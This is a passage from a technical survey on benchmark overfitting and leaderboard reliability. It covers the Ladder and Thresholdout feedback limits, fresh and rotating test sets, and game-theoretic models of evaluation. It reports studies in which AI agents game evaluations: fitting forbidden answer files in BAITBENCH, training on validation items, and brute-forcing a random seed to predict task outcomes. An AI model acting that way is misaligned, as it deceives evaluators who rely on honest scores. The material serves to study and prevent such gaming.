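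These figures are for independent scores. Versions of the same agent tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so the chance errors in their scores are correlated, and picking the highest score inflates the result less. If three quarters of the variance is common to all 20 versions, the excess on 100 tasks falls from 9.3 points to 4.7. An evaluator who knows how many versions the developer tried can correct for the excess, or run the highest-scoring version once on new tasks.

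### Getting answers out of the scores

Combining submissions reveals much more about the hidden answers than choosing between them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and the attacker submits 100 lists of answers made by tossing a coin. Each list scores close to 50%, typically within a point or two. The attacker then reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. The lists now average about 51.3%.

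The attacker then takes the majority answer of the 100 lists for each item. Each list is slightly better than chance, but their errors are nearly independent and largely cancel, so the majority is right on about 60% of the items. The best single list would have scored about 54%. With 400 lists, the combined answers reach about 69%. Blum and Hardt's version discards lists that score below half instead of reversing them, which gives about 57% for 100 lists. On new items, the combined list would score 50%.

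Blum and Hardt prove that the false gain grows at least in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of items. Rounding the scores prevents this only if the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 3 percentage points on 1,000 items. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places at the time. It also limited how often teams could submit, which slows the attack, and based the final ranking on a separate part of the test on which teams had received no feedback.

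Submitting random answers reveals nothing about the hidden tests in most agent benchmarks, because random code repairs nothing. A developer who runs the model on their own computers could still make it skip one task and see whether the total score drops. That would show whether the model's usual solution to that task passes the hidden tests, although random variation between runs would make the result less certain.

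### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, reports a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by more than a step the organiser chooses, say 2 percentage points. If a team's best reported score is 60% and its next submission gets 61.5% on the hidden items, the team sees 60% again. If the submission gets 62.4%, the team sees 62%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest multiple of the step. The team would also see 60% if the submission got 45%, so it cannot use small differences in score to guide later submissions.

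The protection comes from limiting how many different things can happen. Suppose that, over all possible sequences of replies, a developer could end up submitting only M different agents. For one agent fixed in advance, the probability that its score on n items misses its true pass rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. Adding up this probability for all M agents shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, none of their scores is wrong by more than

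$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

When the organiser reports exact scores, M becomes very large, because each possible score can lead the developer to a different next submission. Under the Ladder with a step of 2 points, the reported score can rise only about 50 times, and every other reply repeats the last one. With a suitable step, the error in the best reported score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the team chooses its submissions. Multiplying the number of submissions by ten therefore barely changes this bound. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √(log k/n).

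The guarantee assumes the organiser drew the items independently from the population the score is meant to represent. It covers only the best score so far, not every submission. A team with several accounts can collect several sets of replies, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which removes the advantage of extra accounts.

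For agent benchmarks, small size is the greater obstacle. With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's inequality allows an error of about 33 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with the best step size. Reducing the error to 5 points would take nearly 300,000 items. The guarantee is conservative because it covers every possible strategy, but it gives no useful assurance about a benchmark with a few hundred tasks.

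The Ladder did much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step by comparing each submission, item by item, with the previous best. They attacked it with random answers on 4,000 items, and even when they adapted the attack to exploit the Ladder's replies, its scores stayed within the range expected from luck alone, while Kaggle's method produced strongly inflated scores. They then reran 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as Kaggle. That competition had little overfitting to prevent, so the second test shows only that the Ladder does no harm to an ordinary leaderboard.

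The self-adjusting step can hide real improvements from developers. If two versions of an agent get different results on one task in five, the step on a 500-task benchmark is about 2 points. A developer who makes four real improvements of half a point each may see no change in the reported score until the last one.

### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, a method that gives feedback mainly when something has gone wrong. The developer measures each version of an agent on a public set of items, and Thresholdout compares that score with the score on the hidden set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that the public score holds up, which is a single bit of information. If they differ by more than a threshold, the developer receives the hidden score with random noise added, and this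 uses up part of a fixed budget.

The noise follows the rules of *differential privacy*, a method developed to protect people whose records are in a database. Replacing any one item hardly changes the probability of any reply, so the replies reveal little about particular items that a developer could fit an agent to. For a hidden set of n independently drawn items, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in n if the developer overfits no more than about n² times (ignoring constants, which matter a great deal for small n).

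A developer who tests only sound ideas can thus keep testing almost indefinitely. But Thresholdout assumes that the public and hidden items come from the same population, which is a problem for agent benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-3, the hidden games differ from the public ones by design, so Thresholdout would wrongly count the resulting gap in scores as overfitting and use up its budget on it. A benchmark that uses unfamiliar hidden tasks to test general ability cannot also use its public tasks as the reference for this method.

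### Less overfitting than the theory allows

Researchers had reused some image-recognition tests for almost a decade, with access to exact scores, when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined how much this had made the scores unreliable. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they made new tests for CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. They collected new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test.

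Fitting to the old items, a difference between the two populations of images, and chance can all cause a drop like this. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared many models from different years. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, later models should have gained less on the new one. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the models' ranking hardly changed. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder. By choosing only the easiest new images, they could reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

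The steeper slope may be partly due to a harder test leaving strong models more room to improve, so it doesn't rule out slight overfitting. The stable ranking makes much overfitting unlikely. The old test was reliable for choosing between models, but not for checking whether a model had 80% accuracy, because small differences in how people selected the images changed scores by more than ten points.

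In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 120 Kaggle competitions, which avoided the need to build new tests. Kaggle randomly splits each test into a public part, which gives teams a score after every submission, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. A large gap between the two scores would suggest overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, the two scores nearly always rose together. Even among the top tenth of submissions, any overfitting typically amounted to less than one percentage point. Gaps too large to be explained by chance were more common among these top submissions than among teams' first attempts, so the effect was probably real but small.

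The exceptions are more relevant to agent benchmarks. One competition had a public set of only 90 items, and another had about 4,000 items recorded from seven people. In a third, the organisers' split was not properly random. The four most popular accuracy competitions had between about 3,000 and 530,000 public items, while Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks in all. WebArena's tasks all use six websites, so it resembles the competition with seven people. The Kaggle results are therefore reassuring about repeated use of large tests, but provide little evidence about tests of the sizes common among agent benchmarks.

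Blum and Hardt had already suggested why ordinary research does less damage than a deliberate attack. If researchers use the test only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best, they are following the Ladder without knowing it.

### Ideas that fit into a few words

The formula for ε suggests a further explanation, because ε depends on how many different final models the feedback could have led to, not on how many scores the researcher saw. Someone may run hundreds of experiments and still end up with a method that can be described in one line, such as a familiar type of network with a particular optimiser and batch size. A description that short cannot contain much information about individual test items.

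Bertran, Roth and Wu's *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested this with AI research agents, which are easier to study than people because an experimenter can start a new agent with no memory of earlier work. Each experiment had three roles, all played by Claude Opus. An *explorer* repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a hidden validation set. A *compressor* read the explorer's records and described the successful method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A *reproducer* received only this description, the training data and some starting code, and tried to build an equally good model.

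The eight datasets included census records, images, film reviews and text for training language models. Whenever an explorer set a new best score, Bertran and colleagues had a reproducer try to match it. With 32-token descriptions, reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Without any description, they only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, performance held up with 16 tokens but fell sharply with 8, when the description no longer included the batch size and some details of the network.

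They also ran a one-bit version of the Ladder, in which an explorer learned only whether a model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, these explorers did at least as well on a third, untouched set of items as explorers that saw full scores. Knowing whether each change was an improvement was apparently enough to guide the search.

One-bit feedback also makes M possible to count. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall in about 14 million patterns among the remaining 49 submissions. With 5,000 validation items, the formula gives a maximum error of 4.7 points at the seventh improvement, with 95% confidence across all seven. A sharper version for yes-or-no outcomes reduced the margins on their five classification datasets to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The observed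 gaps were at most 1.9 points. But with 500 items, the basic formula gives 15 points, so the guarantee would still be of little use for a typical agent benchmark.

Bertran and colleagues tested whether their method could detect overfitting by giving explorers the validation items and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. Many explorers then trained on those items. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched items. In all 38 of those cases, reproducers working from 128-token descriptions failed to match the explorer. They failed in only 6 of the other 64.

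This is good evidence that compression exposes crude overfitting, but weaker evidence that it exposes subtle overfitting, because a tolerance of 5% is wide. For a model with 94% accuracy, it is almost five points, which is often more than the gap between the leading agents. The direct comparison with untouched items is more convincing, and it showed no overfitting in the ordinary runs. The argument also holds only if the reproducer has no other source of information about the validation items, such as contamination.

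Agents don't always end up with compact methods, either. The 103-line prompt that GEPA produced for Wang and colleagues includes lessons on individual tasks, and a 32-token summary would lose nearly all of it. Asking developers for a short description of what they changed, then rebuilding the agent from it, might be an easy way to find such cases, although some useful domain knowledge does take many words to describe.

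The situation is different when agents can read the answers. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) set agents a task in which the labels were coin tosses, so no honest method could beat 50%. The agents had to raise a public score. They could open the file with its answers, but their instructions forbade using the answers except through the scoring program. Two AI judges found reward hacking in 16.3% of their assessments of this task. The judges disagreed fairly often (one found it in 11.7% and the other in 21.0%), but some agents evidently fitted the public answers.

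### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

A developer can still pick a version that scored well by luck on Chatbot Arena, despite the site's steady supply of new prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled comparisons on the site between January and March 2025. They found 10 private versions from Google and none from academic laboratories, in addition to Meta's 27. Developers saw the private results and did not have to publish them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

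To measure the advantage, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers' simulations are less useful because the gain depends on how much they assume the versions vary. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

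The site's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, replied that the two copies' error margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes only the better score can rank higher through noise alone. With margins of about 21 points either way, as in the test, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Arena estimates this inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, presumably because it assumes more precise scores.

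Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. If the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real, and the public benefits when the developer releases that version. This defence fits Meta's case badly because the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was a version customised for human preference. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made this clearer.

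Arena's stronger point is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, and the winner's earlier luck does not affect them. But these votes take time to correct the score if the old ones still count. With 3,000 votes from before the release and 2,000 from after it, three fifths of the original excess remains. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) nevertheless labelled a score "provisional" only until it had 2,000 new votes, and only if more than ten models had been in testing at once. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena replaced this rule with a "preliminary" label for every model first tested anonymously. Arena could also drop the earlier votes altogether, as it did in July 2026 for Claude Fable 5 on several leaderboards, without giving a reason in the changelog.

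Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers test several versions and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every score. With errors like those in the test of identical copies, the highest of three scores would still be about 9 points too high, and a developer could test three more versions the following month. Publishing every score would deal with both problems.

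## Rotating and automatically generated tests

A hidden test set stays useful for longer if evaluators limit feedback, and they can also keep supplying new items. They can use only tasks that appeared after a model's training data ended, replace some of the items on a schedule (a *rotating test set*), or write a program that generates tasks on demand. New items make memorised answers useless, but developers can still train for the kind of task, and scores become harder to compare from year to year.

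### Problems newer than the training data

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming-competition sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder, which regularly publish new ones, and records when each was published. To test a model whose training data ends in June 2024, an evaluator uses only the problems published from July onwards. The competition organisers have already written the problems, and a program marks each solution by running it on test inputs. Evaluators can also ask models to repair their code after seeing the test results, which is the closest the benchmark comes to an agent's work.

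There is good evidence that a problem's publication date affects how well models do on it. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that models did far worse on problems from another competition site, Codeforces, if the problems were published after the models' training data ended. On older problems, models' success was closely related to how often the problem appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub.

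A drop after the cut-off date could also mean that the later problems are harder. Comparing two models with different cut-offs helps to separate the explanations. Suppose model A's training data ends in June and model B's in December. A scores 60% on problems from the first half of the year and 45% on those from the second half, while B scores 60% and 55%. B may have seen both groups, so its 5-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the later problems are. The other 10 points of A's 15-point drop probably come from memory. The estimate is rough, because solutions to the later problems had less time to spread across the web before B's data ended.

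Rotating tests need a continuing supply of new problems, and LiveCodeBench's has stopped. According to systems-analysis.ru, its latest public collection as of July 2026 had 1,055 problems, published between May 2023 and April 2025. A model trained on later data may have seen all of them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models, now lists LiveCodeBench under "Legacy Evaluations" on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

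Even with regular additions, few problems would be usable for testing the newest models. The collection grew by about 44 problems a month, so three months would add about 130. On a set of that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points. Waiting for more problems would make the score more precise, but the model would be out of date by then.

The evaluator also has to rely on the developer for the cut-off date, which may not cover later stages of training. And an agent with web access can look up a published solution during the test, no matter when its training ended.

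### Replacing a sixth of the questions

LiveBench relies on regularly replacing its questions, so it does not depend on knowing each model's cut-off date. White and colleagues planned to replace an average of a sixth of its 1,000 questions each month, so that the whole set would turn over in about six months. They remove mainly the oldest and easiest questions and wait a month before publishing new ones, which keeps a sixth of the set private at any time.

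Many of LiveBench's questions are easy to make from recent material. For one task, a program inserts common misspellings into the abstract of a new scientific paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. The original abstract is the answer key. For another, a program shuffles the sentences of a recent film's plot summary, and the model has to put them back in order. LiveBench also rewords problems from recent school mathematics competitions and rearranges the answer choices. Every question has a definite correct answer, so LiveBench doesn't need a language model to judge responses.

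If the updates run to schedule, training data that ended two months before the test may include about half the questions as published, and data that ended five months before cannot include any. But the competition problems were up to 11 months old when White and colleagues reworded them, so a model may still have been trained on the originals.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art performance, describes the same replacement schedule and counts 21 LiveBench datasets in seven categories, up from 18 tasks in six. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that five of the seven suites in a newer version, LiveBench 2.0, test agents on work such as coding and using a browser, and that the questions change with every release. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon led with 87.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra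 and Claude Fable 5.2, which tied at 84.9%.

The best model in White and colleagues' paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 64.7%. Models have improved since then, but the difference of almost 23 points does not measure how much, because the questions and the kinds of task have also changed.

### Comparing scores across versions

The simplest way to keep scores comparable is to run every listed model again on the new questions. White and colleagues planned to do this for at most 50 models and 200 questions a month. To stay within that limit, they keep only about two versions of each model family. The current ranking is therefore fair, but it cannot show how far today's best model is ahead of one dropped two years ago.

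Evaluators can instead *link* the versions, by converting scores on the new set to the scale of the old one. They run some unchanged reference agents on both sets and treat the change in the agents' average score as the difference in difficulty:

$$\hat{s}_{\text{old}} = s_{\text{new}} + (\bar{r}_{\text{old}} - \bar{r}_{\text{new}})$$

Here $s_{\text{new}}$ is a newcomer's score on the new set, $\bar{r}_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar{r}_{\text{new}}$ are the reference agents' averages on the old and new sets, and $\hat{s}_{\text{old}}$ is the newcomer's estimated score on the old set. If the reference agents' average falls from 70% to 62%, the new set is 8 points harder, so a newcomer that scores 62% on it would have scored about 70% on the old one.

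The calculation assumes that the reference agents, including their harnesses and time limits, are unchanged. A company can alter or withdraw a commercial model, whereas an evaluator can store an open-weight model and run it again years later.

Adding the average fall also assumes that every agent's score drops by the same amount on the new tasks. Suppose the stronger reference agents fall from 80% to 75% and the weaker ones from 60% to 49%, an average of 8 points. For a newcomer that scores 88% on the new tasks, adding 8 points gives 96%, while a straight line through the two groups' scores gives 90%. For a newcomer that scores 95%, adding 8 points gives an impossible 103%. Strong models also lost less than weak ones on Recht and colleagues' image tests, which suggests that a line is usually the safer choice.

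Contaminated reference agents cause a more serious error. Suppose the new tasks are only 3 points harder, and the reference agents lose the other 5 points because they had memorised some of the old answers. A new agent that has memorised none of those answers scores 62% on the new set. It would have scored about 65% on the old set, but the formula still gives 70%, as if it had memorised as much as the reference agents.

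The error can build up over several versions. If the evaluator keeps choosing reference agents that have trained on the set about to be replaced, and 5 points of each drop in their scores occur because memorised answers no longer help, six replacements add 30 points of false progress.

This kind of mistake is possible with LiveBench's first two updates. The average score of models included in every version fell by about 1.2%, and White and colleagues conclude that the benchmark was getting harder, but removing memorised questions would also lower scores. They also report that the models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997 from one version to the next. But the first update added 90 questions and the second replaced 132, so most questions carried over each time and the rankings could hardly have changed much.

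A better link would use reference agents whose training data ended before anyone published the old set, because they can't have memorised its answers. If those agents fall by 3 points and newer ones by 8, the 3 points estimate the change in difficulty and the other 5 estimate the newer agents' contamination. However, older agents are usually weaker, and if they fail nearly everything on both sets, evaluators learn little about how the difficulty has changed for strong agents. An evaluator can also keep some hidden items in both versions for comparison, but this exposes those items for longer.

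### Levels made by a program

Generated tests largely avoid the linking problem, because two large sets of tests from the same program have nearly the same average difficulty. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. For each new level, a program randomly chooses features such as the layout and the objects' appearance and starting positions. Some levels may be unsolvable, but Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% can be solved.

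One study trained agents from scratch on sets of 100 to 100,000 game levels and tested them on unseen levels. Agents trained on small sets did much better on their training levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

In another experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order, moving to the next level only when they completed the current one. In most games they learned to get through the first several levels, which looked like steady progress. When Cobbe and colleagues randomised the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the games in general. The figure of 10,000 doesn't carry over to today's language-model agents, which start with far broader training, but the experiment shows how misleading progress on a fixed list of tasks can be.

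Random generation does not help if the generator has a regularity that agents can exploit. Shao and colleagues describe a test in which the agent must work out from a table of data which variables influence which others. The generator always listed causes before their effects. A method that allowed only earlier variables to influence later ones scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without this restriction. Millions of new tables from the same generator would not have exposed the trick, because they would all have listed causes before effects. Shuffling the columns would have removed this regularity.

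Shao and colleagues' second example involves repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The task's random numbers depended on a *seed*, a starting value that determines the whole sequence. An agent tried about 200,000 seeds until it found one that reproduced the data from the first round, then used that seed to pick the best option in every round. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping the seed secret and drawing it from a range too large to search. Shao and colleagues constructed both examples to test their audit method, so the examples show that such tricks work but not how common they are.

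### Humanity's First Exam

Evaluators can also test a model on several variants of a task to find out whether it can solve the task reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The models give a single answer to each question, without tools, so that the results reflect the model and not its harness.

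The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the five, at 92.4%.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, since one wrong answer fails a whole family. Passing a family takes 16 correct answers, from four attempts at each of four questions. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The actual average was much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. This fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. The five best models could solve every family when given several attempts, but not consistently.

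Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the 85.8% does not estimate how reliable these models are on easy questions in general. With 20 attempts per question, 18% of questions would pass this filter by chance even if each model failed on only 1% of attempts, and 64% would pass if each failed on 5%. The filter also disadvantages the five models used for it, and possibly their successors. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, which may have given OpenAI's newer models a slight advantage.

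For agent benchmarks, the scoring rule, which gives credit only for solving every variant in a family, is more useful than the particular questions. An agent that has memorised the solution to one of four variants and can't solve the others gets a quarter of the credit under ordinary averaging, but none under this rule. The rule protects much less against an agent that has practised on thousands of similar families.

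### What new items cannot fix

None of these methods stops a model from specialising in one kind of task. As with the ARC-AGI puzzles, a developer could train a model on its own imitations of LiveBench's misspelling task, and the model might then do well on every future edition. White and colleagues make a similar criticism of benchmarks that only change the numbers in existing mathematics problems, because the new problems still closely resemble what models have seen in training and never get harder. More tasks of the same kind won't reveal the specialisation, so a test of general ability needs a wider range of tasks.

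New tasks can also have old shortcuts. For example, if agents can find the answers in a project's version history, new tasks built the same way will have the same leak. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, agents, harness or scoring change.

The cost of replacing tasks depends heavily on their type. White and colleagues considered LiveBench's monthly work easily affordable, partly because programs could generate many of the questions. Agent tasks are more expensive to run. On LiveBench 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 cost $9.85 per successful task, compared with $2.65 for Gemini 4 Neon. At Fable's cost and success rate, each new set of 200 tasks would cost about $1,700 to run once on one model and over $80,000 to run on 50. Finding suitable tasks also costs money. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that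 Google is offering $50,000 in prizes in a three-week public competition for tasks that leading models still fail.

Each replacement can also introduce new faults. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a guide to running the benchmark with a public library of evaluation code, warns that updates to the questions may break the software, for example if a new type of task needs a different scoring method. Faulty questions may also be replaced before anyone notices them. LiveBench's schedule would have replaced the whole set three times in the 18 months before OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Quick replacement does at least remove the faulty questions. A fault in a generator is worse, because it can affect every item the program makes until somebody corrects it.

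An evaluator can save some of this effort by replacing items when they appear to have leaked, rather than only on a fixed schedule. The evaluator can check older items against each new batch. If recent agents do much better on the old items than on the new ones, and agents trained before the old items were published show no such difference, the old items have probably leaked and should be replaced first.

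## Random choice of tasks and the incentives of developers

New test items do not stop a developer from training only for the kinds of task in a benchmark. An evaluator may be able to discourage this by keeping developers uncertain about which kinds will count. In this argument, a benchmark is a game in which the evaluator first announces how it will choose and score the tasks, and the developer then decides which skills to improve.

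### Two skills and one unit of effort

Suppose users of an agent care equally about two skills, repairing code and operating websites, and its developer has one unit of effort to divide between them. Each skill equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so each further bit of effort adds less skill. If the evaluator announces a test of code repair alone, the developer puts all the effort into code repair. The agent scores 1.00 on the test but has no skill at operating websites, so its average skill is 0.50.

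Now suppose the evaluator tosses a coin after the developer has finished, and tests whichever skill comes up. A developer who spends x on code repair has an expected score of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{x}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1-x}$$

which is highest when x is ½. Each skill is then √½, or about 0.71, and so is the average. The agent's score is lower than before, but its average skill is 41% higher.

The gain depends on diminishing returns to effort. If each skill equals the effort spent on it, the expected score is ½x + ½(1 − x) = 0.50 for every x, and average skill is also 0.50. Users who need both skills for the same job would still prefer an even split, but the coin toss gives the developer no reason to split effort evenly.

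In the square-root case, a published test that weights both skills equally would have the same effect as the coin toss, and the score would not depend on luck. Random choice is useful when testing everything would cost too much, or when the evaluator lacks tests for some skills that matter.

### The evaluation game

In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse an evaluator who knows only some of the relevant tasks. They define a *task* as anything that gives a model a score, from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. The developer may know tasks that the evaluator doesn't, and there may be tasks that neither knows. F is the set of all tasks, and each task f has a weight μ(f) for its importance to society, such as how often people need it done. The evaluator wants to maximise the model's weighted average performance over F. The evaluator first publishes a scoring rule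 and a method of choosing tasks. The developer then builds a model, after which the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

Their first result is that a fixed, published test set cannot guarantee the best outcome if it leaves any tasks out. The proof starts with a model that does not get the top score on the published set. It then adds a task outside the set that this model does best, and that matters enough to outweigh everything else. Society would now prefer this model, but the developer builds one that scores better. The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, but not how often. If training for the published tasks also improves the other skills, the loss may be small.

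Alternatively, the evaluator can pick one task at random from a hidden collection. The developer then has to guess how likely each task is to appear, and gets the highest expected score by maximising average performance weighted by those guesses. This gives the developer a reason to work on any task it thinks might appear, even one the evaluator doesn't have. In the example, average skill is still 0.71 when the evaluator can test only code repair but the developer believes a website test is equally likely.

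Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

$$4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)$$

where B is the largest difference in score that any two models can have on a single task, and $\tilde\pi$ is the developer's belief about which tasks will appear. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the two-skill example, B is 1 and TV is the gap between the developer's probability for code repair and the correct weight of 50%.

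| Developer's probability of a code-repair test | Average skill | Actual loss | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.61 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 2.00 |

No loss can exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once TV reaches ¼. Tightening the proof replaces the 4 in the bound with 2. The losses in the example are much smaller than the bound, and a developer who leans moderately towards the wrong skill does little harm.

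Keeping the tasks secret matters more for developers' incentives than drawing them at random. A developer who maximises the expected score will build the same model whether the evaluator runs one randomly drawn hidden task or averages over the whole hidden collection, because the expected score is the same. The full average would be far less noisy. But a commercial developer can usually see every task that an evaluator runs on its model, so running more tasks to get a more precise score reveals more of the collection.

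### Score noise and leaked tasks

If the evaluator draws k tasks from a collection of N, without repeating any, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\cdot\frac{N-k}{N-1}$$

where σ² is the variance of the agent's scores across the collection. More tasks reduce the noise. They also tell the developer more about what the evaluator tends to test, and over many rounds the developer can go back to specialising.

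Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with the correct weights, sees the chosen tasks after each round and revises its beliefs accordingly. After m tasks have become known, the loss is at most

$$\frac{4Bm}{m+|F|}$$

where |F| is the number of tasks in existence. With 400 tasks, the bound is 0.10B after the developer has seen 10 of them and 0.44B after 50. It reaches B when 4m = m + |F|, that is, when m is a third of |F|. From the 134th task onwards, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing, because the loss could never have exceeded B anyway.

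The table shows the trade-off for an evaluator who holds 90 of the 400 tasks and marks each as passed or failed, when the agent can solve half of them.

| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Rounds until the bound is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 134 |
| 10 | 15 points | 14 |
| 30 | 7.5 points | 5 |
| 90 | 0 | 2 |

None of these options is attractive. Ten tasks a round are too few to tell the leading agents apart, and the guarantee would last about three months with weekly tests.

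The actual loss may still be small after the guarantee ends, because the bound does not account for the possibility that the evaluator's collection is a fair sample of what matters to society. In that case, a developer who studies the collection learns roughly the right weights. On the other hand, the proof assumes that the developer gives its initial belief as much weight as |F| observed tasks. If the developer gave it the weight of only 40 tasks, the guarantee would end after the developer had seen 14, even if 400 tasks existed.

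### Adding new kinds of task

Truong and colleagues propose to keep adding kinds of task that the benchmark has missed. In their model, users complain about the failures they run into, and they complain more often about worse failures. After each round, the evaluator picks a gap that the complaints reveal and moves a share ρ of the benchmark's weight to tasks around it. If ρ is 10%, the original selection keeps 35% of the weight after 10 rounds and 12% after 20. The developer's knowledge of the old selection goes out of date, and the new selection gets closer to what society values. Some error remains because the evaluator fills each gap only approximately.

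Ordinary rotation, by contrast, replaces the items but leaves the same gaps in what the benchmark covers.

Truong and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They used 48 AI models' answers to estimate how much each question depends on each of eight underlying skills, then used these profiles to make a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator had only the 90 tasks that depend on four of the skills. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight.

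When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer neglected the other four skills, however many tasks the evaluator used. When the task was random and hidden, a developer came close to the best possible result if it knew about all eight skills and had enough training tasks of its own. Over repeated rounds without corrections, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. When the evaluator moved 10% or 20% of the weight in each round, the loss rose at first and then shrank. The total loss over 200 rounds ranged from less than 0.09 to more than 7.8. It was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected few gaps, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way.

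The simulation checks the theory but provides little evidence about real developers, because only the question profiles come from real data and the simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes. The capacity limit also builds in diminishing returns, because it requires the squares of the eight skill levels to add up to at most one. This is another form of the square-root rule in the two-skill example.

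Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the number of tasks per round that minimises the sum of the score's variance and the long-run bound on the loss. With 400 tasks, a ρ of 10% and pass-or-fail scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, it gives three or four tasks. The standard error would then be about 27 percentage points, making the score nearly useless for choosing between two good agents. The formula was also inaccurate in the simulation. In one setting it gave about 12 tasks when 34 were best, though many other numbers were almost as good, and in another it gave about 10 when 3 were best.

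Building new tests may take longer than finding the gaps. Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while researchers elsewhere were producing hundreds a year. An evaluator working at that pace may not stay ahead of what developers learn.

### Economic models of hidden incentives

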